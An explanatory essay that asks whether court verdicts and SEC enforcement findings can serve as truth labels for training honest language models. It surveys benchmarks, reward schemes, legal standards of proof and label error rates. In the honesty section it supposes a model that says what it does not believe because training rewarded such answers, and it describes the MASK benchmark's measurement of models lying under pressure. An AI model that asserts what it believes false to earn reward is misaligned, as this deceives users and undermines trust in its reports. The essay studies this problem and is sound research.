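# Are court and regulatory findings reliable truth labels for training honest AI?

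## Truth labels, honest AI and the kinds of legal finding

Developers who want a language model to distinguish true statements from false ones need examples that are already labeled, and courts and regulators regularly make findings that can supply the labels. Suppose the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issues an order finding that company X inflated its revenue. A dataset builder can then give the sentence "X committed fraud" the truth label "true" and use it to train or test a model. The label may be wrong, and even if it is right, a model that has learned to repeat it is not necessarily honest.

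Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a very similar test, *AuditFraudBench*, from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, in which the agency announces action over false accounts, and what the companies had originally told investors. Annotators compared management's explanations with the enforcement record and marked them "Misleading" where they hid the real source of the company's results. The paper describes the releases as "highly credible supervisory signals".

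Enforcement releases and judgments are appealing as truth labels because they are public, numerous and usually give reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that a typical release names the company, the period, the accounting treatment and the financial effect. The findings also draw on work by investigators who can compel documents and testimony, which no dataset builder could pay for. But far fewer cases are usable. The benchmark excludes those with vague periods or thin descriptions of the misconduct, and covers 84 companies.

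In the two tasks that ask for a yes-or-no judgment, the correct answer is always "misleading", because the source contains only companies that the SEC pursued. A model that answered "misleading" to everything would score perfectly. On the first task, with 34 items, five of the eight models did score 100%, though the paper warns against reading much into that. On the second, with 294 passages, the best model identified 24.5% as misleading. The models may be weak, or the passages may not reveal the fraud, since the annotators had the enforcement record and the models had only the passage.

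Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, worked with the same releases but refused to use them as labels for what a filing shows. An enforcement action comes after the filing, they argue, so researchers can use it to choose which company and period to examine, but not to determine what a reader could have seen at the time. The absence of an action doesn't show that a filing was clean, either. Their objection is more about timing and evidence than about whether the SEC gets its facts right, but for their purpose it rules out simply labeling "X committed fraud" as "true".

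### How labels work, and how they go wrong

Ground truth is what is actually the case, checked independently of the thing being tested. The phrase comes from remote sensing, where it meant checking what an aerial image appeared to show. A truth label is only a claim about ground truth. A label that disagrees with ground truth is a label error, and the share of such labels is the label error rate.

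In supervised training, the developer shows the model labeled statements and adjusts it until it reproduces the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and gradually gives more of the answers that score well. *TruthRL* (2025) describes two ways to score answers. The simpler one gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as an invented answer. The other gives 0 for abstaining.

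If a jury wrongly finds that X committed fraud, and the builder labels that claim "true", then under the second scheme a model that says "X committed fraud" scores +1. A model that declines to answer scores 0, and one that correctly says X did not commit fraud scores −1. The middle score is meant to protect caution, and it does make declining to answer score better than denying the fraud, but repeating the jury's mistake scores highest.

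*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a second model to look for contradictions between an answer and a set of retrieved documents, and rewards the answer only if it finds none. The paper explicitly uses agreement with reliable sources as a proxy for factual correctness. Most people would count a court judgment as a reliable source, so a court's error could enter the reward when the judgment is retrieved, even if nobody writes a label by hand.

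Label errors are also fairly common in ordinary question sets that don't involve courts. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which adapts English speech benchmarks into Korean, found wrong answers in 221 of 4,308 source items, or 5.1%. The rate ranged from 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems to 13.4% in Web Questions, where answers go out of date or have several acceptable versions. An item counted as an error only if two language models both flagged it, so these figures cover fairly obvious mistakes.

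*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes how such mistakes also spread, because builders freeze labels at release and later benchmarks copy them. Land and Bikel look for bad labels by giving the same items to 114 models and finding questions on which the stronger models are more likely to contradict the official answer. A strong model that weighed several other models' opinions judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. This method is unlikely to work on verdicts, because it needs models that have learned the answer from something other than the label, and what a model has learned about X's alleged fraud probably comes from reports of the verdict.

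How errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. Scattered errors tend to average out over a large training set, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers who study hallucination (a model's confident inventions) often label answers automatically, by comparing them with a short reference answer. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference then counts as a hallucination. When the paper's automatic labels were compared with a human's labels of factual correctness for 900 answers, many of the automatic methods erred mostly by marking correct answers as hallucinations. Telling the judging model to look for factual correctness instead of support in the reference improved agreement with the human for most combinations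 of judging and answering model.

Labelling from court records has the same problem as the strict automatic judge, because both test for agreement with a record when the aim is to test for truth. Checking the labels may not reveal the problem, since a coder can misread a judgment or accurately copy a court's mistake. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Japanese financial statements with 865 training and 224 test examples for detecting accounting fraud, used a language model to decide from the reasons stated in documents whether a case was fraud. A check suggested that fewer than 5% of the fraud labels were off target. This is some evidence that the model read the documents well, but the check could not have caught a document that was itself wrong.

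Lie detection researchers have had to grade their labels for this reason. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on software that detects lies in text. They classed labels taken from judges' decisions in trial transcripts as "directly inferred". This class ranks below verifiable labels and labels from experiments that tell participants to lie or be truthful, but above labels based on human impressions. Only 36 of the reports, about 12%, used verifiable ground truth. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) uses nearly the same grades for its collection, and its largest group, 22 datasets, likewise has labels that nobody can verify statement by statement.

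Loconte and colleagues also estimate that classifiers score about five percentage points lower on directly inferred labels than on verifiable ones, which they take as a sign that the inferred labels are noisier. The comparison is across different datasets, so some of the gap may have other causes. Their classification of labels is more useful here, because they class a judge's decision as a decent proxy for the facts rather than as the facts themselves.

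### Honesty and accuracy

Accuracy means saying what is true, whatever one believes, while honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. Well-informed, sincere people are both accurate and honest, which may be why people often use the two words interchangeably.

Suppose a jury convicts X of fraud, but X is innocent. A model that believes the verdict and tells a user that X committed fraud is honest but wrong. Now suppose another jury convicts Y, who is guilty. A second model believes Y is innocent, but tells the user that Y committed fraud because training rewarded answers of that kind. This model is dishonest even though its statement is accurate.

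Philosophers have long accepted cases of the second sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied under this definition, even though his statement was true. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not lied.

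Applying this to a model requires some account of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise, leaving open whether machines have beliefs in the human sense. They first place the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. Then they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If its statement under pressure contradicts the belief those answers show, they count it as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with ground truth.

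Ground truth affects only the accuracy score, so a false verdict used as ground truth would lower the measured accuracy of a model that knew better but leave its honesty score unchanged. Training on truth labels, by contrast, rewards answers that match the label, whatever the model believes. Even with perfect labels, it would reward the second model above, which thinks Y innocent, for saying what it does not believe. A model trained on correct labels might come to believe them, which would remove the problem, but the definition does not guarantee this and it would need to be tested by experiment.

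Developers' own standards of honesty add to the difficulty. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to hold confidence in proportion to the evidence, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. A model that had learned to accept every official finding could not meet that standard. Anthropic also asks the models not to create false impressions through technically true statements. A model that thinks X is innocent can honestly report that a jury convicted X, but not in order to make the user think X committed the crime.

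### What each kind of outcome supports

"Legal finding" is used broadly here to mean any official determination that a builder might copy into a dataset as a label. The fact-finder, who decides what happened, may be a jury, a judge sitting without one, or a hearing officer in an agency. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the fact-finder may accept it. American law has three main standards.

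Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, is met when the evidence makes a claim more likely true than not, even if only slightly. Clear and convincing evidence is a considerably higher standard, which requires a firm conviction that the claim is highly probable. It applies to some civil claims, including fraud in a number of states. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, requires evidence that leaves no doubt serious enough for a sensible person to act on, though fanciful doubts may remain.

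The table describes ordinary US practice. Settlements are in it for comparison, since most of them determine nothing.

| Outcome | Who decides | Standard of proof | Proposition the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdict | Jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | The jurors held that the evidence proved the offence charged |
| Civil verdict for the claimant | Jury | Usually preponderance; clear and convincing for some claims | The jurors held that the evidence proved the claim to that standard |
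| Judge's finding of fact | Judge sitting without a jury | Whichever standard governs the case | The judge held that the evidence proved a particular, stated fact |
| Guilty plea | Defendant, with a judge's approval | No trial, so no fact-finder applies the trial standard | The defendant gave up a trial and accepted conviction, usually admitting the charge |
| Acquittal | Jury or judge | Beyond reasonable doubt, which the prosecution did not meet | The prosecution did not prove guilt |
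| Settlement | The parties | None | The parties agreed to end the dispute on certain terms |
| Consent order | The parties agree; a court or agency issues the order | None that a trial has tested | The party accepted the order's terms, often without admitting the allegations |
| Agency decision after a hearing | Hearing officer or the agency's heads | Usually preponderance | The agency held that its record proved a breach of its rules |

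None of the entries in the last column reads "X committed fraud". The closest is the judge's finding of fact, which at least identifies an event. A jury's bare verdict gives only a conclusion, without the facts behind it, and that conclusion is partly legal. Whether X booked the sale in March is a question of fact, but "X committed fraud" combines several such facts with a ruling about what the law counts as fraud. Lawyers have never found a clear line between fact and law.

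Acquittals are the easiest findings to mislabel. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove guilt, not that the person is innocent. A developer who labels "X committed fraud" as false after an acquittal has added a fact that no one found. A civil jury may later hold X liable for the same conduct, and both verdicts can be proper because the civil jury needs less proof. A program that turns outcomes into labels would then mark "X committed fraud" as false after the first verdict and true after the second.

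Fact-checkers' verdicts raise a milder version of the problem, because fact-checkers are trying to say whether a claim is true, while the parties to a settlement are trying to end a dispute. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) used word-matching rules to turn fact-checkers' verdicts into "true" or "false", and set aside 6,646 claims whose verdicts did not fit cleanly into either category.

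A trial judge refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup in which the bank admitted nothing. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that he should not have required the SEC to establish the truth of its allegations first, as SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit Reverses Judge Rakoff’s Rejection of No-Admission SEC Settlement with Citi* reports. The court wrote, "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism" (quoted in Edwards, 2016, *Of Truth, Pragmatism, and Sour Grapes*).

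Nobody could infer much from a settling company's silence either, because from 1972 the SEC would settle only with parties who promised not to deny its allegations in public. The agency dropped that condition in May 2026 and will not enforce the old promises, according to Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026). Parties can still settle without admitting the allegations. A dataset builder may now find an SEC order describing a fraud and a public statement from the company denying it, both about the same set of accounts, when no fact-finder has decided which is true.

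## What a legal finding claims to establish

When a court has to choose between an allegation and a denial, its answer deserves to be taken seriously because the process has safeguards that rarely apply to labeling training data. Witnesses testify under oath and risk prosecution if they lie. Each side questions the other's witnesses and has a strong incentive to find weak points. Judges who sit without a jury usually publish their reasons, so anyone can compare them with the evidence. The losing side can also appeal.

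Cross-examination is probably the most important of these safeguards. A committee note in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as the factors in weighing a witness's testimony, and a lawyer can probe all three. If a bookkeeper testifies that X inflated its revenue, X's lawyer can ask whether she saw the invoices herself, why she remembers the month, and what she meant by "adjusted". Tuzet (2013), in *Arguing on Facts*, defends the traditional view that such procedures are the best means of finding the truth. His opponents think a trial cannot aim at truth, because the lawyers are fighting to win and the judge only referees. Tuzet replies that a decision cannot be just in substance unless it gets the facts right, so argument about facts is still directed at truth.

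The safeguards don't cover every finding, though. Juries do not explain their verdicts, and a guilty plea avoids cross-examination altogether.

Lawyers also disagree about what a verdict is. Temple Law School's *Are Verdicts About "The Truth?"* (2022) contrasts the word's Latin origin, "saying of the truth", with the view that a jury's job is not to determine what happened. Acharya, in *Adjudicating Uncertain Facts*, accepts that judges cannot guarantee accurate findings in civil cases and bases their authority on the procedure instead. *Truth Factory* goes further and argues that trials make truth rather than just reveal it. That may be a fair account of legal truth, but it doesn't work for ground truth, because whether X booked the sale in March was already a fact before any court heard about it.

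### Where legal truth and factual truth part

The legal philosopher Robert Summers distinguished formal legal truth, which is whatever the fact-finder finds, from substantive truth, which is what actually happened. He considered truth a fundamental aim of courts and thought the two would ideally coincide. But he also thought a legal system could have good reasons to let them diverge, because courts have to be fair, work within limited time and reach a definite decision. On this view, a court can do everything it should and still make a finding that would be a false training label. Several ordinary features of the law lead to such errors.

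Courts exclude some evidence for reasons that have nothing to do with its reliability. If police search X's office unlawfully and find a second set of accounts with the real revenue figures, an American judge will often keep those accounts out of a criminal trial to discourage such searches. The jury may then acquit X without seeing the real figures.

The burden of proof settles cases in which nobody knows what happened. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), a ship had sunk in calm water in the Mediterranean. Its owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine very unlikely, but accepted it because he had more or less ruled out wear and tear. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed him. It held that a judge who finds neither explanation convincing can rule against the party with the burden of proof,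 here the owners. The insurers won without a finding that wear and tear sank the ship, so their win doesn't justify labeling that claim as true.

A legal presumption lets a court accept a fact that the evidence has not proved. Many legal systems presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead. A court can properly declare the person dead, and the spouse can remarry, even if the missing person is living under another name in another country.

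Time limits can end a case before anyone examines the facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five-year limit on civil penalties for fraud starts when the fraud occurs, not when it is discovered. A company that hides a fraud for long enough can escape the penalty. If a court dismisses the SEC's claim as too late, a dataset builder who labels "X committed fraud" as false has misread the dismissal.

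Finality can keep a ruling in force after higher courts have rejected it. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued 114 defendants in England over tax refunds that it said it should never have paid. In 2021 a judge dismissed all the claims under a rule that stops English courts from collecting tax for foreign states. SKAT successfully appealed on that point against other defendants, but chose not to raise it against the broker ED&F Man. The UK Supreme Court's summary of a later round of the dispute, *Skatteforvaltningen (The Danish Customs and Tax Administration) (Appellant) v MCML Ltd* (2026), explains that the mistaken ruling therefore remained final between SKAT and that broker. The full judgment, *Skatteforvaltningen (The Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v MCML Ltd* (Sales and Doherty, 2026), notes that a party that loses on an issue normally cannot reopen it against the same opponent,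 even if the result turns out to be legally wrong.

That judge's mistake was about law, but finality also protects findings of fact. Blackstone Chambers, a group of barristers, reports a case in which an immigration tribunal found that two people did not cheat in an English-language test. The Home Office did not appeal, and a later court barred it from repeating the allegations against them.

Appeals are also a weaker check on facts than they appear. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge found that a city had refused a woman a job because of her sex. An appeals court read the evidence differently and reversed. The US Supreme Court restored the original finding, holding that appeal judges must accept the trial judge's reading of the evidence if it is plausible, even if they would have decided the case differently. This rule is sensible, partly because the trial judge saw the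 witnesses, but it means that "affirmed on appeal" is not a second, independent check of the label. *Unsafe Verdicts* (Risinger, 2004) proposed reforms to give special recognition to claims that a convicted person is factually innocent.

Exclusion of evidence, the burden of proof and time limits mostly help defendants. If a builder labels an accusation as false whenever the defendant wins, many of the errors will be true accusations labeled as false, and a model can learn that pattern. Summers also describes jury nullification, which adds to these errors because jurors acquit someone they believe guilty when they object to the law or the punishment.

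### Events or evidence

When a jury convicts X of fraud, its verdict is "guilty", and newspapers usually report that as a fact about X. Courts could make the limits of the finding clear by having the jury report that the evidence it heard persuaded it that X committed fraud.

Charles Nesson of Harvard Law School argued in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that the legal system has a reason to present verdicts as statements about what happened rather than about the evidence. If verdicts were only about the evidence, the public would learn that people get punished when someone can prove fraud, rather than that people who commit fraud get punished, and this would encourage them to hide the proof. Nesson thought this helped to explain why juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, and why courts resist convicting on bare statistics, a puzzle known as the proof paradox.

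If Nesson is right, a verdict's confident wording is a poor guide to how likely the verdict is to be true. The wording serves deterrence and public acceptance, and it would be the same after a close case as after an overwhelming one. A language model trained on court reports would get the same unqualified sentence in both cases.

Park (1986), in *The Hearsay Rule and the Stability of Verdicts*, responded to Nesson's similar explanation of the ban on hearsay (second-hand testimony) as a way of protecting verdicts from later doubt. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, objected more broadly, rejecting the claim that courts should avoid convicting people under acknowledged uncertainty. He pointed out that eyewitness testimony can leave just as great a risk of error as a statistic, though the risk is less obvious. He thought the preference for hiding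 that risk reflected "squeamishness rather than coherent morality".

Shaviro objects mostly to the practice, however, which leaves much of Nesson's description intact. Both accounts imply that the legal system sometimes prefers forms of proof that make uncertainty harder to see. This is a problem for teaching a model to express the right amount of confidence.

### When one court uses another's finding

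Judges face the same problem as dataset builders when someone offers an earlier finding as proof of what happened. The English Court of Appeal took a strict approach in *Hollington v. F. Hewthorn and Company, Limited* (1943). Two cars had collided in Essex in 1940, and magistrates convicted one of the drivers of careless driving. The other driver died after the lawsuit over the crash had begun, which left his father, who was suing for the estate and for himself, with no direct evidence of the accident. The father offered the conviction instead, but the court refused to admit it, and he lost.

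The judges held that the conviction was "only proof that another court considered that the defendant was guilty". The civil court did not know what evidence or arguments the magistrates had heard, so it could not tell how much weight to give their conclusion without trying the case again. The judges compared the conviction to the opinion of a bystander, who may describe the crash to a court but may not give an opinion on whose negligence caused it. They added that if convictions counted as evidence, acquittals would have to count as well.

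A builder who has only the record of a conviction is in much the same position as that civil court. But the Court of Appeal accepted that in many cases, perhaps most, nobody would question the conviction, so the case is not good evidence that convictions are unreliable. Lord Justice Jackson (2022), in *Re W-A (Children: Foreign Conviction)*, reviews the later debate and quotes a judge who thought the real basis of the rule was fairness. On that view, each judge must decide on the evidence in front of them, however reliable someone else's opinion may be.

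The rule also produced strange results. The Law Reform Commission of Western Australia's *Evidence of Criminal Convictions in Civil Proceedings* explains that a newspaper sued for libel by a man it had called a criminal could not use his conviction in its defense. A British law reform committee complained in 1967 that the rule seemed to treat a conviction as equally likely to be right or wrong.

Parliament responded with the *Civil Evidence Act 1968*. Under section 11, a civil court must presume that a person convicted by a UK court committed the offence "unless the contrary is proved". The driver in the 1940 crash would now have to show that he had not driven carelessly. Section 13 is stricter when a convicted person sues for libel or slander. The conviction is then conclusive evidence that they committed the crime, so they cannot try to prove otherwise.

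So the same conviction, from the same trial, can be open to challenge in a claim about a car crash and beyond challenge in a libel case. Both sections apply only while the conviction stands. If an appeal court quashes it, the presumption disappears, even though the past event has not changed. A builder who copies a conviction into a dataset may therefore have a label that the courts no longer accept a year later.

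Parliament left much of the old rule in place. Jackson lists cases in which judges have continued to exclude arbitration awards, the findings of public inquiries and disciplinary tribunals, and foreign convictions. *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual findings in subsequent proceedings* (Curtis, 2026) describes a recent decision that an employment tribunal's findings were irrelevant and inadmissible in the High Court. But the rule is not absolute. *When are findings of a civil court admissible in a criminal trial* (Green, 2025) discusses a prosecution in which the jury heard about earlier civil injunctions because the injunctions helped explain the sequence of events and the defendant's motive.

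*Re W-A* concerned a man with a Spanish conviction for sexually abusing a child, who had moved in with a woman and her two daughters. English judges have excluded foreign convictions from ordinary civil claims, but the Court of Appeal held that this rule does not apply in family proceedings. There, the conviction counts as proof unless the man shows that the court should not rely on it. The court departed from the rule because of the need to protect children, not because of any special feature of Spanish trials. How far a court will rely on a finding therefore depends partly on the harm that ignoring it could cause, which differs between a child protection case and a training set.

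In American federal courts, Rule 803(22) of the United States Code's *Rules of Evidence* lets a party use a final conviction as evidence of any fact essential to it, provided the crime carries a possible sentence of more than a year. According to the accompanying committee note, the rule leaves out minor convictions because people often have little reason to fight them. Anyone collecting labels faces the same problem, since a driver may pay a fine simply because contesting it would cost more.

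Under this rule, even a serious conviction does not bind a later jury. The committee cites a case in which a man convicted of arson claimed on his fire insurance, and the second jury found for him despite learning of the conviction. The rule also restricts whom a conviction can be used against. Prosecutors cannot prove that stamps were stolen by showing only that other people were convicted of stealing them, because the defendant had no chance to question the witnesses against the thieves.

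Rule 803(22) does not cover civil judgments or acquittals, as *Judgment of Previous Conviction* points out. A separate provision of Rule 803 allows factual findings from official investigations as evidence in civil cases, unless the circumstances suggest that they are untrustworthy. This supports using regulators' findings as evidence, but a court that admits such a finding can still hear evidence against it, while a model trained on the finding as a truth label has no such opportunity.

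Issue preclusion, which English lawyers call issue estoppel, has a much stronger effect. It stops a party from disputing an issue that a court decided in an earlier case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had proved at trial that a company misled its shareholders in a statement about a proposed merger. The US Supreme Court allowed shareholders to rely on that finding in their own lawsuit. If the SEC had lost, the shareholders could still have tried to prove that the statement was misleading, because they had taken no part in the SEC's case.

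Courts confine preclusion to issues that the first case had to decide. The UK Supreme Court gives two reasons in its 2026 summary: preclusion can keep people with a good claim out of court, and nobody should have to fight over unimportant points in case they matter later. SKAT's first claim against the broker ED&F Man had alleged only negligence, so SKAT was free to allege fraud in a later one. A long judgment may contain hundreds of statements of fact, many of which neither side had any reason to contest. A program that extracts all of them as "true" gives them a status that the law reserves for the few that were necessary to the decision.

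### Convictions without an admission

A defendant who pleads no contest, or nolo contendere, accepts conviction without disputing the charge or admitting to it. Defendants often choose this plea because they expect the victim to sue, and the victim could use an ordinary guilty plea as an admission against them.

Rule 803(22) expressly excludes no-contest convictions. In *United States v. Nguyen*, a federal appeals court held that a no-contest conviction is not enough by itself to prove that the defendant committed the crime. It can still prove that the defendant was convicted. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the use of a 1981 no-contest conviction in a prosecution for immigration offences because the government needed to prove only that the defendant had a conviction, not that he had committed the earlier crime. A dataset can preserve this distinction only if it records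 the plea as well as the outcome.

An Alford plea is harder to spot. Henry Alford faced a murder charge in North Carolina and a possible death sentence. He pleaded guilty to a lesser degree of murder, but told the court that he had killed no one and was pleading guilty to avoid execution. The US Supreme Court held in *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970) that a judge could accept such a plea if the defendant chose it intelligently and there was strong evidence of guilt.

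An Alford conviction is some evidence of guilt because the plea requires strong evidence. But no fact-finder has tested that evidence at a trial, and the defendant has denied the crime. Because the plea is formally a guilty plea, Rule 803(22)'s exception for no-contest pleas does not by its terms cover it, and courts have disagreed about how much it proves in later cases. A builder who assumes that every guilty plea contains a confession would wrongly train the model to treat Alford as having confessed.

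### Two verdicts on O. J. Simpson

In June 1994 someone killed Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman in Los Angeles. Prosecutors charged Brown Simpson's former husband, the retired football player O. J. Simpson, with both murders, and a jury acquitted him in October 1995. The victims' families also sued him, and in February 1997 a civil jury found that he had wrongfully caused Goldman's death and attacked Brown Simpson. The jury awarded $33.5 million in total.

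The verdicts are compatible because the civil jury needed less proof than the criminal one. Someone who thought he was 80% likely to be the killer could reasonably have voted for both.

The evidence differed too. Simpson exercised his right not to testify at the criminal trial, but the families' lawyers made him testify in the civil case. There he denied ever owning the unusual kind of shoe that had left bloody prints at the scene. The jury then saw photographs, discovered only after the acquittal, of him wearing shoes of that kind. The second jury might therefore have reached a different verdict from the first even under the same standard of proof.

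Both verdicts remained valid. But a program that treats them as statements of fact will label "Simpson killed Ronald Goldman" as false in 1995 and true in 1997, and one of those labels must be wrong.

It is hard to find a simple rule that resolves this contradiction. Keeping the verdict reached under the stricter standard would select the acquittal, but an acquittal is weak evidence of innocence because the standard is so strict. Keeping the later verdict would select the civil one, but only because the civil trial happened to come second. The builder could discard all acquittals and keep the findings against defendants. That would remove the contradiction but leave a dataset like *AuditFraudBench*, in which a model can score perfectly on yes-or-no questions by assuming that every accusation is true.

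## From standards of proof to error rates

The two Simpson verdicts were compatible because the juries applied different standards of proof. Even if a standard of proof is really a probability, it doesn't by itself give the error rate of the labels, because it applies to a single case and the error rate depends on all the cases that reach a decision. A civil finding requires more than 50%, but that doesn't mean nearly half of civil findings are false. Likewise, if a conviction requires 90%, it doesn't follow that one in ten convictions is false.

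### A threshold set by the cost of mistakes

Legal probabilism is the attempt to analyze trials with probability theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), its supporters read preponderance of the evidence as a probability above 0.5, clear and convincing evidence as roughly 0.75 to 0.8, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as about 0.9 or 0.95. The probability is a degree of belief based on the evidence, since X either inflated its revenue or didn't. Most legal scholars do not accept the approach, but it dates back to at least 1837, when the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson wrote that a juror should convict only if the probability of guilt "reaches a certain limit", as translated in *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019).

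The usual way to find that limit is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a jury thinks there is a probability p that X committed fraud. If the jury convicts, the expected cost is 1 − p, the chance that X is innocent, times the cost of a false conviction. If it acquits, the expected cost is p times the cost of letting a guilty defendant go. Convicting has the lower expected cost when

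p / (1 − p) > (cost of a false conviction) / (cost of a false acquittal).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as people usually assume in a civil dispute, the right-hand side is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

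Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, explains the civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, as the rule that minimizes expected loss when a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends a recent version of this account, in which judges minimize "expected justice costs". Pardo and Cheng find that the same standard minimizes the largest probability of error facing either party, a result that doesn't require estimating how many claims are sound.

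The formula is only as reliable as the estimates of harm that go into it. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that each false acquittal for a violent crime leads to 1.2 further violent crimes. He put the harm of a false conviction at 2.2 on the same scale, because it harms the innocent prisoner and also leaves the real offender free. Those figures would put the threshold at about 65%, and Laudan wanted a lower standard of proof for repeat violent offenders. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, replies that such numbers are little more than guesses and that jurors don't reason with known probabilities.

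Courts have mostly refused to express standards of proof as numbers. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses, a Nevada judge gave jurors a scale from zero to ten. He put the civil standard just above five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The state's supreme court reversed, calling reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warning that numbers might lower the prosecution's burden. Dataset builders therefore have no official threshold to look up, and experiments are needed to learn how jurors interpret the standards.

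### Why the threshold is not the error rate

Even an official number for the standard of proof would not determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose fact-finders are perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 70% of the defendants they consider 70% likely to be guilty are guilty, and the same holds for every other probability. Suppose also that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With a threshold of 50%, the defendants found guilty have an average probability of guilt of 75%, so 25% of the findings against them are wrong. With a threshold of 90%, the average is 95% and only 5% of the findings against them are wrong. But the defendants not found guilty now have probabilities from 0% to 90%, with an average of 45%, so 45% of them are guilty.

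The stricter threshold makes the positive labels much more accurate, but it raises the share of all decisions that are wrong from 25% to 41%. If fact-finders are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 always gives the fewest expected errors in total, however the cases are distributed. A threshold of 0.9 comes from treating a false conviction as nine times as bad as a false acquittal, but in this example there are 81 false acquittals for every false conviction, not nine.

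The threshold sets an upper limit on the error rate. If fact-finders are calibrated and convict only when they put the probability of guilt above 0.9, no more than 10% of convictions should be false. The real figure could be far lower if, for example, most convicted defendants were caught on camera. By the same reasoning, up to 90% of acquittals could be false, so the threshold barely limits that rate.

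Calibration is a strong assumption, too. Kaye notes that the probability in this theory is personal, so two people with different experience can hear the same evidence and reach different figures. The theory does not ensure that either person's figures match how often such defendants are guilty.

A second example, also with invented numbers, counts outcomes instead of using probabilities. A court tries 1,000 defendants, of whom 900 are guilty. It convicts 90% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent. The right-hand column shows the same court, with the same two conviction rates, when only 500 of the defendants are guilty.

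| | 900 of 1,000 guilty | 500 of 1,000 guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 830 | 550 |
| Convictions of innocent people | 20 (2.4% of convictions) | 100 (18%) |
| Acquittals | 170 | 450 |
| Acquittals of guilty people | 90 (53% of acquittals) | 50 (11%) |

In the first column, the court convicts a fifth of the innocent people it tries, but nearly all its convictions are correct because it tries so few innocent people. More than half of its acquittals are of guilty people. If a builder labeled the charge "true" after each conviction and "false" after each acquittal, 11% of the labels would be wrong overall. Positive and negative labels need separate error rates because that figure is too high for the "true" labels and too low for the "false" ones.

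The right-hand column has more false convictions than false acquittals, although the court treats each defendant as before. DeKay (1996) makes this point in general in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. A jury that convicts only at 91% certainty can produce any ratio of the two errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and how many defendants are guilty. So Laudan could not derive a two-to-one ratio of errors from the premise that one error is about twice as bad as the other. Findley reports that this ratio of errors was also part of Laudan's proposal.

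Allen (2025), in *Larry Laudan, the Pursuit of Truth, and the Meaninglessness of Burdens*, goes further and argues that nobody can know what effect an instruction on the burden of proof will have. In one of his examples, defendants who deserve to win are cautious and tend to avoid trial, so a larger share of the plaintiffs at trial deserve to win. Lowering the civil threshold from 0.5 to about 0.4 would then reduce errors. This is consistent with the rule that 0.5 is always best, because that rule assumes the fact-finder's probabilities are calibrated. In Allen's example they are too low for the cases that reach trial, since a plaintiff whose case is rated at 0.45 is more likely than not to deserve to win.

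Allen adds that every ruling on evidence also changes the result. If one state lets defendants keep more conversations confidential than another, its prosecutors have a harder task under the same formal standard. Error rates from one court may therefore be a poor guide to those in another. But concluding from this that burdens of proof are "largely meaningless" seems too strong, because a stricter standard still produces fewer false convictions and more false acquittals, other things being equal.

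Both examples above assume that someone knows who is guilty, but Findley points out that in most real cases nobody does. New evidence sometimes exposes a false conviction, but false acquittals are almost never exposed. He also doubts that acquittals by jury nullification count as errors. That question matters less for labeling events, because if X committed fraud, the label "X did not commit fraud" is false whatever the jury's reasons for acquitting.

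### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a developer tests a model on a set of allegations and scores its answers against court findings. The model is right with probability a, and a label is wrong with probability e. The model gets a point when it and the label are both right. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers. If the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy is

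a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

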